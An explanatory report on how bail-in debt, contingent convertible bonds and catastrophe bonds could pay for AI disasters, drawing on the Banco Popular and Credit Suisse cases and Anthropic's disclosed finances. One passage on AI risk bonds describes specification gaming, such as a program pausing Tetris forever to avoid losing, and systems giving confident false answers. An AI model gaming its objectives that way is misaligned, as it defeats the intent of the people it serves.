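Those who finance a bank take losses in a set order. Shareholders come first, then holders of contingent convertible bonds (CoCos), then holders of other subordinated bonds, which rank below ordinary debt, and then bail-in bondholders. Ordinary creditors and large depositors are among the last to take losses, and a public scheme protects small deposits.

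| Claim on the bank | Before | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 80 | 0 | 70 (new shares) |
| CoCos | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Other subordinated bonds | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Bail-in bonds | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Ordinary debts and large deposits | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Protected deposits | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| **Total assets** | **1,000** | **870** | **870** |

The first three groups lose everything, which covers 120 of the loss, and the bail-in bondholders lose the other 10. The bank now has just enough to pay what it owes, but it has no capital left to absorb another loss. The authority therefore turns the remaining 70 of bail-in bonds into new shares. The former bondholders now own the bank, and depositors have lost nothing.

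A bankruptcy court would impose the losses in much the same order, but it could take years, and a bank's customers need access to their money the next business day. The law therefore lets an authority act over a weekend, without a shareholder vote, once it decides that the bank is failing or likely to fail. That authority is the Single Resolution Board for the largest banks in the euro area and FINMA, the financial regulator, in Switzerland.

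AWP's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* (2026) reports that the Swiss regulator FINMA's preferred plan for the bank UBS is a bail-in that keeps the whole group running in a restructured form. FINMA adds that the rescue would also need large-scale government liquidity support, meaning cash to meet withdrawals. Turning debt into shares reduces what the bank owes but brings in no cash.

CoCos are supposed to take effect earlier. Most are triggered when the bank's capital ratio falls to a set level. This ratio is shareholders' capital divided by assets, with riskier assets counting for more. International rules put the trigger at 5.125% or higher, and some banks chose 7%. If the bank in the table had risk-weighted assets of 800, its ratio would start at 10%. A loss of 40 would cut the ratio to 5% and trigger the CoCos, and converting the 20 of CoCos into capital would raise it to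 7.5%. The contracts usually also let the regulator trigger the CoCos by declaring that the bank is no longer viable.

Over 360 banks issued more than $714 billion of contingent convertible bonds (CoCos) from 2009 to 2022 (Choi and Zhang 2025, *Creditors, Shareholders, and Losers In Between*).

### Write-down or conversion

A CoCo's effect on shareholders depends on what happens to the bond after the trigger. For example, if a company has assets of 800, owes 200 on a CoCo and has 100 shares, its shares are worth 600, or 6 each.

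| What happens to the CoCo | Number of shares | Value of each share | Old shareholders | Bondholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 6.00 | – | – |
| Write-down to zero | 100 | 8.00 | +200 | −200 |
| Conversion into 20 shares | 120 | 6.67 | +67 | −67 |
| Conversion into 40 shares | 140 | 5.71 | −29 | +29 |

The company is worth 800 in every row, so whatever one group loses, the other gains. A write-down gives the shareholders 200. Conversion into 20 shares replaces the bondholders' debt of 200 with a sixth of the company, worth 133, so the shareholders gain 67. The shareholders lose only with conversion into 40 shares, which gives the bondholders two-sevenths of the company, worth 229, and leaves the shareholders 29 worse off.

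Neither group gains or loses if the bondholders end up with a quarter of the company, since their 200 was a quarter of 800. That takes 33⅓ new shares, for a conversion price of 200 ÷ 33⅓ = 6, which is what a share was worth just before the conversion. The conversion price was 10 with 20 new shares and 5 with 40. Shareholders therefore lose only if the conversion price is below what a share is worth just before the conversion.

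A conversion price fixed on the day of issue will usually be too high for conversion to penalise shareholders, because the trigger tends to come after the share price has fallen. Suppose a company has assets of 1,400, 100 shares and no debt except a contingent convertible bond (CoCo) of 200. Its shares are worth 12, so a conversion price of 12 looks fair. An accident then costs the company 600, and its shares fall to 6. The bond converts into only 16⅔ shares and the share price rises to 6.86, so conversion offsets a small part of the shareholders' loss.

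### Banco Popular and Credit Suisse

Banco Popular, a Spanish bank with many bad property loans, ran out of cash in June 2017 as depositors withdrew their money. On 7 June the Single Resolution Board cancelled the bank's shares and CoCos, turned its other subordinated bonds into new shares, and sold the new shares to Santander for one euro. Bondholders lost about €2 billion, and taxpayers paid nothing. Santander raised about €7 billion from its own shareholders to strengthen the combined bank.

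Investors bore losses in order of seniority, starting with the most junior, but the CoCos' own trigger played no part. Popular had reported a capital ratio of about 10% at the end of March, far above the level at which its CoCos would convert. The CoCos absorbed losses only because the resolution authority stepped in, so ordinary bail-in debt would have absorbed them too.

On 19 March 2023, as part of UBS's emergency takeover of the collapsing Credit Suisse, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its CoCos, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Shareholders should have borne losses before CoCo holders, but they received one UBS share for every 22.48 of their own. The state also promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses and offered a liquidity backstop of up to 100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*.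 Regulators had promoted CoCos as a way to avoid public rescues, but Credit Suisse needed public support as well as the write-off.

About 3,000 investors appealed, and in October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled for them in a lead case. Its press release, *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), gives two main reasons. (AT1, short for additional tier 1, is the regulatory name for this kind of bond.) First, the condition in the contract had not been met, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the public support supplied liquidity, not capital. Second, cancelling the bonds seriously interfered with property and needed a clear legal basis. The government had amended an emergency ordinance on the day of the rescue to provide that basis, but the court found the amendment unconstitutional.

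The court has not yet decided whether the investors will get their money back. FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal the ruling, and UBS also appealed. The Federal Supreme Court then suspended the ruling, so the bonds remain worthless for now (Mondaq, *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*). The appeal was still open on 22 October 2026 (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026).

Bondholders have done worse on side issues. In March 2026 the Supreme Court refused three of them access to FINMA's exchanges with UBS (Bloomberg Law, *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files*, 2026). In July a US appeals court rejected a claim for about $370 million, ruling that Switzerland had acted as a regulator and was immune. SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab* also reports that a group of Japanese investors is pursuing an arbitration claim.

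In *How Credit Suisse's CoCos could rise from the dead*, Proud (2025) thought the bondholders had a fair chance of winning, because the Supreme Court usually agrees with the lower court. He also warned that UBS might have to cover their losses, and compared the case with a dispute over bonuses that the government had cancelled in the same rescue. The Supreme Court has since overturned the lower court's ruling in the bankers' favour in that dispute. But the judges relied on the public interest in keeping state aid out of bankers' pay, and that argument doesn't obviously extend to people who lent the bank money.

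The Popular write-off has fared better in court. The European Union had passed a law allowing it three years before it happened, and the EU's General Court dismissed the main challenges in 2022. Switzerland has since published rules that define FINMA's powers and rank CoCo holders ahead of shareholders, according to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025).

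### Whether CoCos made banks safer

Choi and Zhang think the experiment with contingent convertible bonds (CoCos) has failed, and they call the present arrangement "a regulatory fiction". They argue that triggering a CoCo adds to a bank's capital but gives it no cash to pay depositors once a run starts. It also shows depositors which bank is weak, which speeds up the run. They propose that regulators trigger CoCos early, and at several banks at once, so that the market cannot pick out the one in trouble. If that proves too costly or too hard, they would abolish CoCos.

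Popular and Credit Suisse both support the first argument, since each ran short of cash while its reported capital looked adequate. But Choi and Zhang's evidence comes mostly from banks in crisis, and any bank that CoCos made more careful in ordinary years would not be among them.

The effect of CoCos on shareholders' risk-taking depends heavily on the conversion terms. Hilscher and Raviv (2014) modelled a bank with CoCos and found that the right terms can almost remove shareholders' reason to take extra risk. Berg and Kaserer (2015) studied CoCos that banks had sold and found that nearly all of them would transfer wealth from bondholders to shareholders, as the write-down and the conversion into 20 shares did in the earlier example, which gives shareholders more reason to take risks. Fatouh, Neamțu and van Wijnbergen (2021) found that banks that issued CoCos did take more risk, and that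 the increase was larger when the terms diluted shareholders less.

Avdjiev and colleagues (2020) found a more favourable result: after a bank issued CoCos, the price of insuring its other debt against default fell, especially if the CoCos convert into shares. This is compatible with the less favourable findings, because CoCo holders absorb losses before the bank's other lenders, which protects those lenders even if the bank becomes more reckless. The study also found that stronger banks were more likely to issue CoCos, and Goncharenko, Ongena and Rauf (2021) found that riskier banks tended to avoid them. This suggests that a voluntary scheme would attract the firms that least need it.

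### Who has lent money to an AI developer

Nobody appears to have published a detailed design for AI bail-in debt or AI CoCos, so the adaptation below is original analysis. It applies the banking rules to what Anthropic has disclosed about its finances.

Anthropic has very little debt to bail in. It owed $6.2 billion on 30 June 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), or about half a percent of its value at the end of its first day of trading. All of it was in notes held by Amazon that can convert into Anthropic shares instead of being repaid in cash. These notes are convertible, but they differ from CoCos because their holder gains from converting when the company does well. Mowshowitz regards them as already converted in practice. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic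 took a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion in 2026 because these notes and related instruments rose in value.

A group of banks has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion more, but with guarantees and security over assets, so the banks would probably collect before victims did. Anthropic also has the option to issue another $77 billion of convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

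Much of the funding for Anthropic's chips is indirect. A separate company borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to Anthropic, and Broadcom backs most of the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another worth $63 billion. Bailing in Anthropic's own debt would not impose losses on those lenders, who have more reason to study Broadcom's finances than Anthropic's safety practices.

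A regulator that wanted bail-in debt would therefore have to make developers issue it, as bank regulators did. Ten percent of Anthropic's first-day value would be $127 billion, more than a sixth of all the CoCos that 360 banks sold in fourteen years. Investors might not buy that much. The $25 billion of investment-grade bonds that SpaceX sold in June 2026 had no clause that wiped them out after an accident, yet The Business Times reports that their price immediately fell so far that it stunned lenders.

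Selling the debt would still change the developer's incentives only slightly. Suppose the $1 trillion firm from the first section, with its 1% chance of disaster, issues $100 billion of bail-in debt and keeps the cash. Lenders who charge exactly their expected loss would want about $1 billion, or $0.5 billion if further testing halved the risk. That saving would raise the value of the testing to shareholders from $6 billion to $6.5 billion, compared with $501 billion for society.

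Even that assumes lenders notice the testing and reward it. The interest margin on Anthropic's $15 billion facility ranges from 0.75 to 1.25 percentage points, depending on the company's credit rating. If Anthropic drew the whole amount, the difference between the lowest and highest margins would be $75 million a year in interest.

### Suppliers as the main creditors

The largest claims on Anthropic come from contracts for computing power. Its commitments were $895.4 billion at the end of September, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion in possible payments under contracts without fixed amounts.

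If Anthropic collapsed, its suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts, and those claims would generally rank alongside the victims'. Suppose victims win $1 trillion, suppliers claim the full $895 billion, and Anthropic still has the roughly $240 billion that it held after its listing:

- With equal ranking, victims receive about $127 billion and suppliers about $113 billion.
- If suppliers rank behind victims, victims receive all $240 billion.
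- If an authority cancels the $6.2 billion of notes instead, victims gain less than $1 billion.

The first line overstates the suppliers' claims, because they could rent much of the capacity to someone else. Even so, a clause in supply contracts that puts victims' claims ahead of suppliers' would probably help victims more than a new class of bond would. Unlike bondholders, suppliers can also cut off the computing that a developer needs. They might charge more for accepting the clause, which would put a price on the developer's risk. But each supplier wants to keep a very large customer, so it may not cut off the computing until it is too late.

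In a disaster as large as the first section's example, the ranking of claims hardly matters. Even if the suppliers' full $895 billion shared proportionally with $100 trillion of other claims, the suppliers would receive less than 1% of what is left.

### What replaces the capital ratio

A bank's capital ratio usually falls as its loans go bad, which gives some warning. An AI developer's accounts could look excellent until a catastrophe happened, so its capital ratio would fall only after the harm.

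A financial trigger could also be met when no one has been harmed. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* argues that AI companies have borrowed far more than their likely revenue can repay. If that is right, a CoCo with such a trigger would be most likely to convert because of an ordinary crash, and investors would be pricing the chance of a bubble.

A trigger based on the share price has the same fault, because a company's valuation can fall without an accident, as Anthropic's did in late 2026. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. After a company briefing on its finances and a 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 on 5 November, they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The trigger has to be a safety event, such as a regulator's order to withdraw a model.

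Choi and Zhang's advice to trigger conversion early fits AI well, since conversion after a near miss might still change what the developer does next. However, the prospect of dilution also gives the developer a reason not to report near misses. Choi and Zhang's advice to hide the weak firm among several others does not fit AI. Publicity can make a viable bank fail, but the prospect of losing customers after a serious safety failure should help deter an AI developer.

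The conversion price also needs a different rule. Anthropic has about 13 billion shares. Suppose it had sold a $100 billion CoCo that converts at the listing price of $83, and an accident cut its shares to $20:

- Converting at $83 creates 1.2 billion shares and lifts the price to about $25.
- Converting at $20 creates 5 billion shares and leaves the price at $20.
- Converting at $10 creates 10 billion shares and cuts the price to about $16.

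To punish shareholders, the contract therefore has to set the conversion price at a fraction of the market price after the event. But bondholders would then receive more shares the lower the price fell, so they might bet against the company to push the price down. Choi and Zhang cite the legal scholar Hilary Allen as an early critic who expected CoCos to encourage such short selling. Bondholders would also profit from the accident, since in the last case they would swap a $100 billion debt for shares worth about $157 billion.

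Giving the new shares to somebody else would solve the second problem. In the small example, with assets of 800, the company could cancel the CoCo and issue 100 new shares to a fund for victims. Each share would be worth 4. Bondholders would lose 200, the old shareholders would lose another 200, and the fund would own half the company, worth 400. Both groups would want to prevent the accident. The fund's shares would be worth much less after a disaster that destroyed the business, so this works best for accidents that the developer survives.

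### Who may hold the bonds

An investor who owns both the shares and the CoCo can cancel out the penalty. In the small example, someone who owns a tenth of each loses 20 on the bond when the company writes it down, but gains 20 on the shares. Several of the most likely buyers of an Anthropic CoCo already own Anthropic shares. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the listing price, The Tech Portal reports, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom among those who bought more shares privately. A rule on AI CoCos would have to bar large shareholders and funds that hold mostly AI companies from buying them.

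Banks should not hold many of these bonds, because an AI disaster would then weaken the banking system when people most needed it. International rules already discourage banks from holding one another's loss-absorbing debt. The UK restricted sales of CoCos to ordinary savers in 2014, since few of them could judge how likely the trigger was to be met. That leaves pension funds, specialist credit funds and similar investors, some of whom may know little about AI and would probably rely on a rating or an inspector.

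In a bank, conversion can also transfer control, because the bondholders become the owners and can replace the managers. At Anthropic it would not, because the founders' special share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many ordinary shares exist. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also describes a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by business partners, and conversion into that class would give bondholders no vote.

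Dilution would still cost the founders money, since their combined stake was worth about $150 billion at the listing price. But according to Mint, each founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing a vote in the special share. Founders who had done so would keep control but lose very little money from dilution.

### Recapitalising a firm that should stop

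Bail-in is designed to keep a bank open, but after an AI disaster the public may want the developer to shut down. Cancelling $100 billion of its debt would leave a company that had just proved dangerous with more money to spend, and unless a regulator intervened, it could use that money to train its next model.

Letting the company go bankrupt is also risky. Someone must keep guarding the model's weights, shut down copies that customers are still running and help investigators, and a company without money cannot pay people to do this. A bankruptcy trustee normally tries to sell the assets for the best price, and the most valuable asset might be the model that caused the harm.

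The Swiss plans for UBS suggest a middle course. FINMA wants the legal power to sell a whole failing bank, or to close it gradually through partial sales, in case a bail-in is not the best option. An authority could similarly bail in an AI developer's creditors but suspend training and releases. The company would keep enough money to look after its models, and the authority could sell the harmless parts of the business. A liability reserve could fund the care of the models in advance.

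If the bonds convert into shares, restarting the model may be the quickest way for the new owners to raise the value of their holdings. Former bondholders would want their money back, and a victims' fund that owned half the company would want its shares to recover so that it could pay more people. A write-down creates no new owners, but it benefits existing shareholders by cancelling debt. Neither version would keep a dangerous model switched off, so a regulator has to order the shutdown, and the order must bind whoever ends up owning the company.

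It is also unclear whether an AI developer would need a bank-style rescue. The Open Markets Institute argues that a technology company's collapse would not spread through the financial system the way a bank's would. On that view, ordinary bankruptcy with special rules for the models would be enough. The case for bail-in is stronger if hospitals, banks and government offices depend on one company's models and could not switch quickly. The rescue might then need public money as well, as FINMA expects for UBS.

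No American authority has the legal power to bail in an AI developer. Congress could create that power, or a regulator with power over developers could require a bail-in clause in every bond and supply contract. Either would have to happen before the disaster. Switzerland wrote its rule on the day it was needed, and more than three and a half years later investors still do not know whether their losses were lawful.

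## Catastrophe bonds sold to outside investors

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors who may have no other connection with the developer, whereas bail-in debt and CoCos impose losses on people who chose to lend to it. Investors in a catastrophe bond bet that a particular disaster will not happen, and if it does, their money pays for part of the damage. Insurers have used these bonds since the mid-1990s, mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes, and researchers have recently adapted them to AI in two ways.

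### Following the money

The sponsor of a catastrophe bond is the company that wants protection, usually an insurer. For example, a Florida insurer might want $200 million of hurricane cover for three years.

1. The insurer arranges for a special-purpose company, often in Bermuda, that exists only for this deal. Because the company is legally separate, the insurer's creditors can't take its money if the insurer goes bankrupt.
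2. The special-purpose company sells $200 million of bonds to investors and puts the proceeds into safe assets, such as short-term US government debt. These assets are the collateral.
3. Each year the insurer pays the investors a spread. At 6.6%, about the average for bonds sold in the second quarter of 2026, that comes to $13.2 million. The investors also receive the interest on the collateral. If government debt pays 4%, they earn about 10.6% a year in total.
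4. If a hurricane meets the trigger, for example by costing the insurer more than an agreed amount, the special-purpose company sells the collateral and pays the insurer, which uses the money to settle claims. The investors lose some or all of their principal.
5. If three years pass without such a hurricane, the investors get their $200 million back.

An ordinary insurer promises far more than it holds, because its customers rarely all suffer disasters in the same year. A catastrophe bond is backed by a dollar for every dollar of cover, which protects whoever relies on the payout but makes the cover expensive.

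### The market in 2026

Investors held $67.6 billion of catastrophe bonds in late November 2026, according to the trade news service Artemis (*Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*). Sponsors had sold $22 billion of them since January. The full-year record is $25.6 billion, set in 2025 (Artemis, *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report*, 2026). Sales under Rule 144A, a US rule that limits buyers to large institutions, were already heading for a new yearly record (Evans, *144A catastrophe bond issuance set to break annual issuance record in 2026*, 2026).

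Buyers include specialist hedge funds, endowments, family offices and life insurers, and savers can invest through funds. Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking* (2026) reports that investors earned roughly 6.5 percentage points more than on US government debt in February, down from about 11 points in early 2023, because so much new money had arrived. That was still above the historical average of about 5 points. Spreads vary widely with the risk, and ranged from 1.95% to 26% in the second quarter. In December Safepoint (2026), which insures homes on the Gulf Coast, announced a $250 million hurricane bond with a spread of only 3.25%.

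Investors also like these bonds because hurricanes don't depend on the stock market. Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu* (2026) reports that the bonds move little with other investments and that an index of them returned 7.7% a year between February 2002 and March 2026.

Investors have plenty of money for insuring disasters, but they mostly prefer familiar ones. More than 80% of the second quarter's sales covered storms, earthquakes and fires in the United States. In the first half of the year, sponsors sold only $385 million of bonds, about 2% of the total, on other kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and terrorism. The market is also small compared with the losses an AI catastrophe could cause. All the world's catastrophe bonds add up to a little more than a quarter of the roughly $240 billion that Anthropic alone had after its listing.

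Catastrophe bonds are part of a larger pool of outside money in reinsurance. The broker Aon put that pool at a record $136 billion for 2025, according to The Business Times' *Hedge fund money is reshaping a 180-year-old insurance model*. An analyst at the rating agency Fitch worries that some investors in related vehicles are "naive" about the smaller disasters they have agreed to cover. If investors are naive about hailstorms and floods, they will be much more so about AI catastrophes.

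### Earlier bonds on man-made risks

Sponsors have occasionally used catastrophe bonds for disasters that people cause. These four are the closest precedents for an AI bond.

| Year and sponsor | Size | What it covered | Could the sponsor cause the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, FIFA, football's world governing body | $262 million | Cancellation of the 2006 World Cup because of terrorism or a natural disaster | Hardly |
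| 2016, Credit Suisse, through the insurer Zurich | 220 million Swiss francs | The bank's operational losses, such as rogue trading, fraud and computer failures | Yes |
| 2019, Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer | £75 million | Pool Re's claims from terrorist attacks in Britain | Hardly |
| 2023, Beazley, an insurer | $45 million | Claims above $300 million from a single cyber event | Only by insuring careless customers |

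FIFA could do little about terrorism, so investors had little reason to worry that the bond would make it careless. The Credit Suisse bond is a better guide to AI, because the bank hired the traders and ran the computers that could trigger the loss. Its investors relied partly on a large deductible. They lost nothing until the bank had lost about 3.5 billion francs in a year, so the bank still had good reason to prevent most accidents.

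These bonds protected the sponsor's finances and paid nothing directly to outsiders. Any benefit to victims came through the sponsor's insurance policies. An AI bond meant to compensate the public would have to name a recipient other than the sponsor, such as a victims' fund. Otherwise the money could go to a bankrupt developer, whose suppliers would claim a share of it.

Investors have become more used to cyber risk since 2023. Artemis' latest list of deals includes a $200 million bond in the PoleStar Re series, which Beazley uses for cyber risk. But cyber bonds are still not a large part of cyber cover, and a sponsor can limit them to losses that insurers have spent years learning to measure.

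### Bonds for data centres

The catastrophe bonds most likely to carry an "AI" label soon would cover data centre buildings. Banks that finance data centres can't get enough insurance for projects worth tens of billions of dollars, so insurers and brokers are considering catastrophe bonds of up to $1 billion for one site or a group of sites. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*, relaying an April 2026 Financial Times report, says the bonds would mainly cover natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes. Insurers are planning separate arrangements for cyberattacks and business interruption at the sites.

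A catastrophe bond that covers damage to data centres would compensate the owner of a flooded data centre and, through the owner, its lenders. It would pay nothing if a model running in an undamaged data centre helped someone make a biological weapon. Cover for cyberattacks would likewise protect a data centre that was attacked, but not cover harm done by the models running in it.

Even for buildings, Brad Adderley, a Bermuda lawyer who works on these deals, expects outside investors to provide at most about half of the protection, according to Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026). Traditional reinsurers can take on more risk with the same capital because they don't have to hold enough to pay every possible claim in full. Adderley is also unsure when data centres will become a large part of the market.

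### Two designs for AI

The two proposals for AI share the structure of an ordinary catastrophe bond, but they cover different harms.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds for large disasters, such as an AI-run cyberattack that badly damages a power grid. A frontier developer would sponsor the bond and pay investors a yearly amount. A special-purpose company would hold the investors' money and release it if a defined catastrophe occurred. Developers might buy this cover voluntarily, because they already face lawsuits and can't tell how far courts will extend their liability. Regulators could also require a minimum amount of cover for a licence, as they do with insurance for nuclear plants.

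AI risk bonds focus on harm that today's systems already cause. Their designers set aside the debate about whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. The bonds cover "rogue behaviour", in which a system departs from its stated objectives or safety rules and causes harm. One example is specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose, like a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another is a system that keeps giving confident but false answers where accuracy matters.

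| | AI catastrophe bonds | AI risk bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Extreme disasters | Rogue behaviour by current systems |
| Who defines the payout event | The contract, using court decisions, measurable events or industry-wide losses | Each issuer, before it sells the bond |
| Role of the law | Could require developers to buy cover | Complements rules such as the EU's AI Act |
| Why safer developers pay less | A safety index changes the yearly payment | Auditors rate the developer, and investors accept a lower return |
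| Size | $350–500 million at first, across five developers | Not specified |

The catastrophe bond market could absorb a deal of the size Reti and Weil have in mind, since State Farm sold $1.5 billion of bonds in a single transaction in May 2026. Reti and Weil think AI bonds could grow to $3–5 billion within years. But $500 million shared among victims of the $100 trillion accident in the earlier example would pay only five dollars for every million dollars of harm. Bonds of this size are better suited to smaller losses, such as those from a serious attack on one hospital network.

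An AI bond would also lack one of the main attractions of a hurricane bond, whose losses are largely unrelated to the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably cause technology shares to fall sharply, so investors would lose their principal just as their other investments were losing value. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology stocks while they collect interest on the bond. The bets would make money in a disaster but lose money whenever technology shares rose, so investors would want a higher return to compensate.

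The proposal for AI risk bonds lets each issuer define the payout event because even the developers can't foresee every way a system might go wrong, and a regulator's list would soon be out of date. It relies on investors to demand a higher return from a developer that writes a vague or narrow definition.

Investors would probably avoid a bond with a vague definition of what triggers a payout, or demand a higher return on it, because they can't price a bond if they don't know when they will lose money. But they would welcome a narrow definition, because it makes a payout less likely. For example, they would accept a low return on a bond that pays out only if a chatbot causes 10,000 deaths in a single day. The developer would get cheap cover that it could advertise, and almost no victim would ever collect from it. The proposal's auditors are supposed to give weak definitions a poor rating,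 and they would have to judge the definition on behalf of victims. Otherwise a regulator would have to set a minimum standard for what the bond covers, which is part of the work that the designers hoped to leave to the market.

### When strangers carry the loss

A catastrophe bond moves the loss to outside investors, who have no say in how the developer trains or releases its models, so the developer may take less care. By contrast, a reserve funded by the developer puts its own money at risk, and a CoCo with the right terms dilutes the developer's shareholders when it converts.

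Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $600 million of harm, for which it would be fully liable. Extra testing would halve that chance. The table shows what the testing is worth to the developer on average each year, with and without a $500 million bond that pays victims before the developer does.

| | Developer's own loss in an accident | Value of the testing to the developer |
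|---|---|---|
| No bond | $600 million | $3 million |
| Bond with a fixed yearly payment | $100 million | $0.5 million |
| Bond whose payment follows the risk exactly | $100 million | $3 million |

If the yearly payment is fixed, testing saves the developer only half a percent of the $100 million it would still owe, or $500,000. If the payment falls by as much as the investors' expected loss, testing also saves the developer half a percent of $500 million, or $2.5 million, so it has as much reason to test as before.

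A catastrophe bond would hardly weaken a developer's incentive to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it, because its shareholders would lose everything with or without the bond. But they would also have no reason to pay for the bond, just as Shavell's judgment-proof firms have little reason to insure. Without a law requiring bonds for such disasters, a developer would therefore choose them only for accidents it could afford, where they weaken its incentive to be careful.

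Lawmakers could copy the Credit Suisse deductible and let the bond pay only after the developer had paid a large sum itself. For a company worth $1 trillion, a $50 billion deductible would keep its own money at risk in almost any accident with a precedent. The bond would then add money for victims of a worse accident, and its effect on how careful the developer is would depend on the yearly payment.

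The two designs differ in how quickly that payment could respond to changes in a developer's safety. Reti and Weil would add a surcharge that rises or falls with a safety index, so a developer that became careless would pay more before the bond matured. In the AI risk bond, investors judge the developer when they buy. A catastrophe bond typically lasts three to five years, and a frontier developer may release several new models in that time. The bond's market price would fall if investors learned of a dangerous release, but the developer would pay nothing extra until it sold its next bond.

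Catastrophe bonds have rarely rewarded careful behaviour. In 2025 North Carolina's insurer of last resort for coastal property sold a $600 million bond that encourages homeowners to fit stronger roofs. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, describes it as the first catastrophe bond to reward reducing the risk before a disaster, after several failed attempts. Counting stronger roofs is much easier than measuring how safely an AI laboratory trains its models.

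### What full collateral buys

Insurance is efficient because it pools many independent risks, but a fully collateralised bond on one developer pools none. A critic might therefore ask why the developer should pay outside investors to set money aside when it could do so itself. The designers of AI risk bonds concede the lack of pooling, but argue that pooling helps little with rare and severe AI accidents and that full collateral guarantees payment in a situation where an insurer might be insolvent.

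Victims would get the money only if the collateral kept its value. In 2008, the collateral for four catastrophe bonds lost value because Lehman Brothers, the bank that had guaranteed it, failed. Sponsors have since mostly used funds that hold short-term government debt, which would be safe after nearly any disaster except one that overwhelmed the government too.

The guarantee addresses the worry about insurers, but a developer could provide the same guarantee by putting its own cash in a trust, possibly for less. Under the earlier assumptions about returns, cash in a trust costs the developer 6% a year. Reti and Weil assume that an AI bond would lose 2% of its principal in an average year, so a developer using its own money would bear a total cost of about 8% a year. They expect bond investors to charge 10–14%. A developer with $240 billion in cash might therefore prefer a trust. A bond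 makes more sense for a smaller developer without spare cash, or for a government that wants victims to be able to collect more than the developer owns.

### Whether the market can do the checking

Reti and Weil hope that a bond market would show how risky each developer is. They argue that even a failed sale would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

In July 2026 *Underwriting the Agent Economy* took a more sceptical view. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Kvist co-founded, led the work, and contributors included people from insurers, universities, AI companies and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They expect catastrophe bonds to cover only a small part of the most extreme risks. Full collateral makes the bonds expensive, and even in cyber insurance they provide only about 0.5% of the cover. Investors also know far less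 than the developer about its models, and it is costly to assess and quantify the risk before a bond can be sold. The report concludes that bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits.

The company that led the report has an interest in that conclusion, but the proposals themselves largely support it. Reti and Weil's safety index needs independent assessors, and the AI risk bond needs accredited auditors and standard tests. Weil contributed to the report, though contributors did not have to endorse all of it. Regulators would also learn less from a failed sale than Reti and Weil hope, since investors might refuse a bond simply because they couldn't understand it.

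The remaining disagreement is whether investor demand would create good auditors or the auditors have to come first. The history of cyber insurance offers some evidence that they have to come first. Insurers began selling cyber policies in the late 1990s, and the first cyber catastrophe bond followed about 25 years later, once insurers had records of claims and models of large attacks.

AI risk could reach the market sooner as a small part of a larger bond. Adderley says sponsors increasingly combine property disasters with cyber or specialist risks in a single deal. An insurer could add a small amount of AI cover to a hurricane bond, and investors who would not buy a bond that covered only AI risk might accept it. However, they would receive one spread for the whole bond, so nobody could tell from it how dangerous they thought the AI was.

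## Choosing the event that makes investors pay

The trigger for a hurricane bond can be a set wind speed at a named weather station. A bond on a frontier AI developer needs an equally definite trigger, but lawyers have to write it years in advance for a disaster nobody has seen. Five kinds of trigger look usable: court-awarded damages, a measured event, losses across the whole industry, a regulator's decision, and a fall in an audited safety rating. The table compares their speed, their basis risk (the chance that the trigger and the real harm do not match), how open they are to dispute, and the ways someone could manipulate them.

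| Trigger | Speed | Basis risk | Room for dispute | How someone could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-awarded damages | Years | Low, if victims can sue | Large, but courts exist to settle it | Settling privately, or too generously |
| Measured event | Days or weeks | High | Small, if the definition is clear | Tampering with the measurements, or causing the event |
| Industry-wide losses | Months or years | High for any one victim | Moderate, over which losses AI caused | Inflating or relabelling claims |
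| Regulator's decision | Hours, or never | Moderate | Large, often after investors have lost the money | Lobbying |
| Fall in a safety rating | Possibly before any harm | High, since a bad rating may lead to no accident | Moderate | Preparing for the tests, or picking a lenient auditor |

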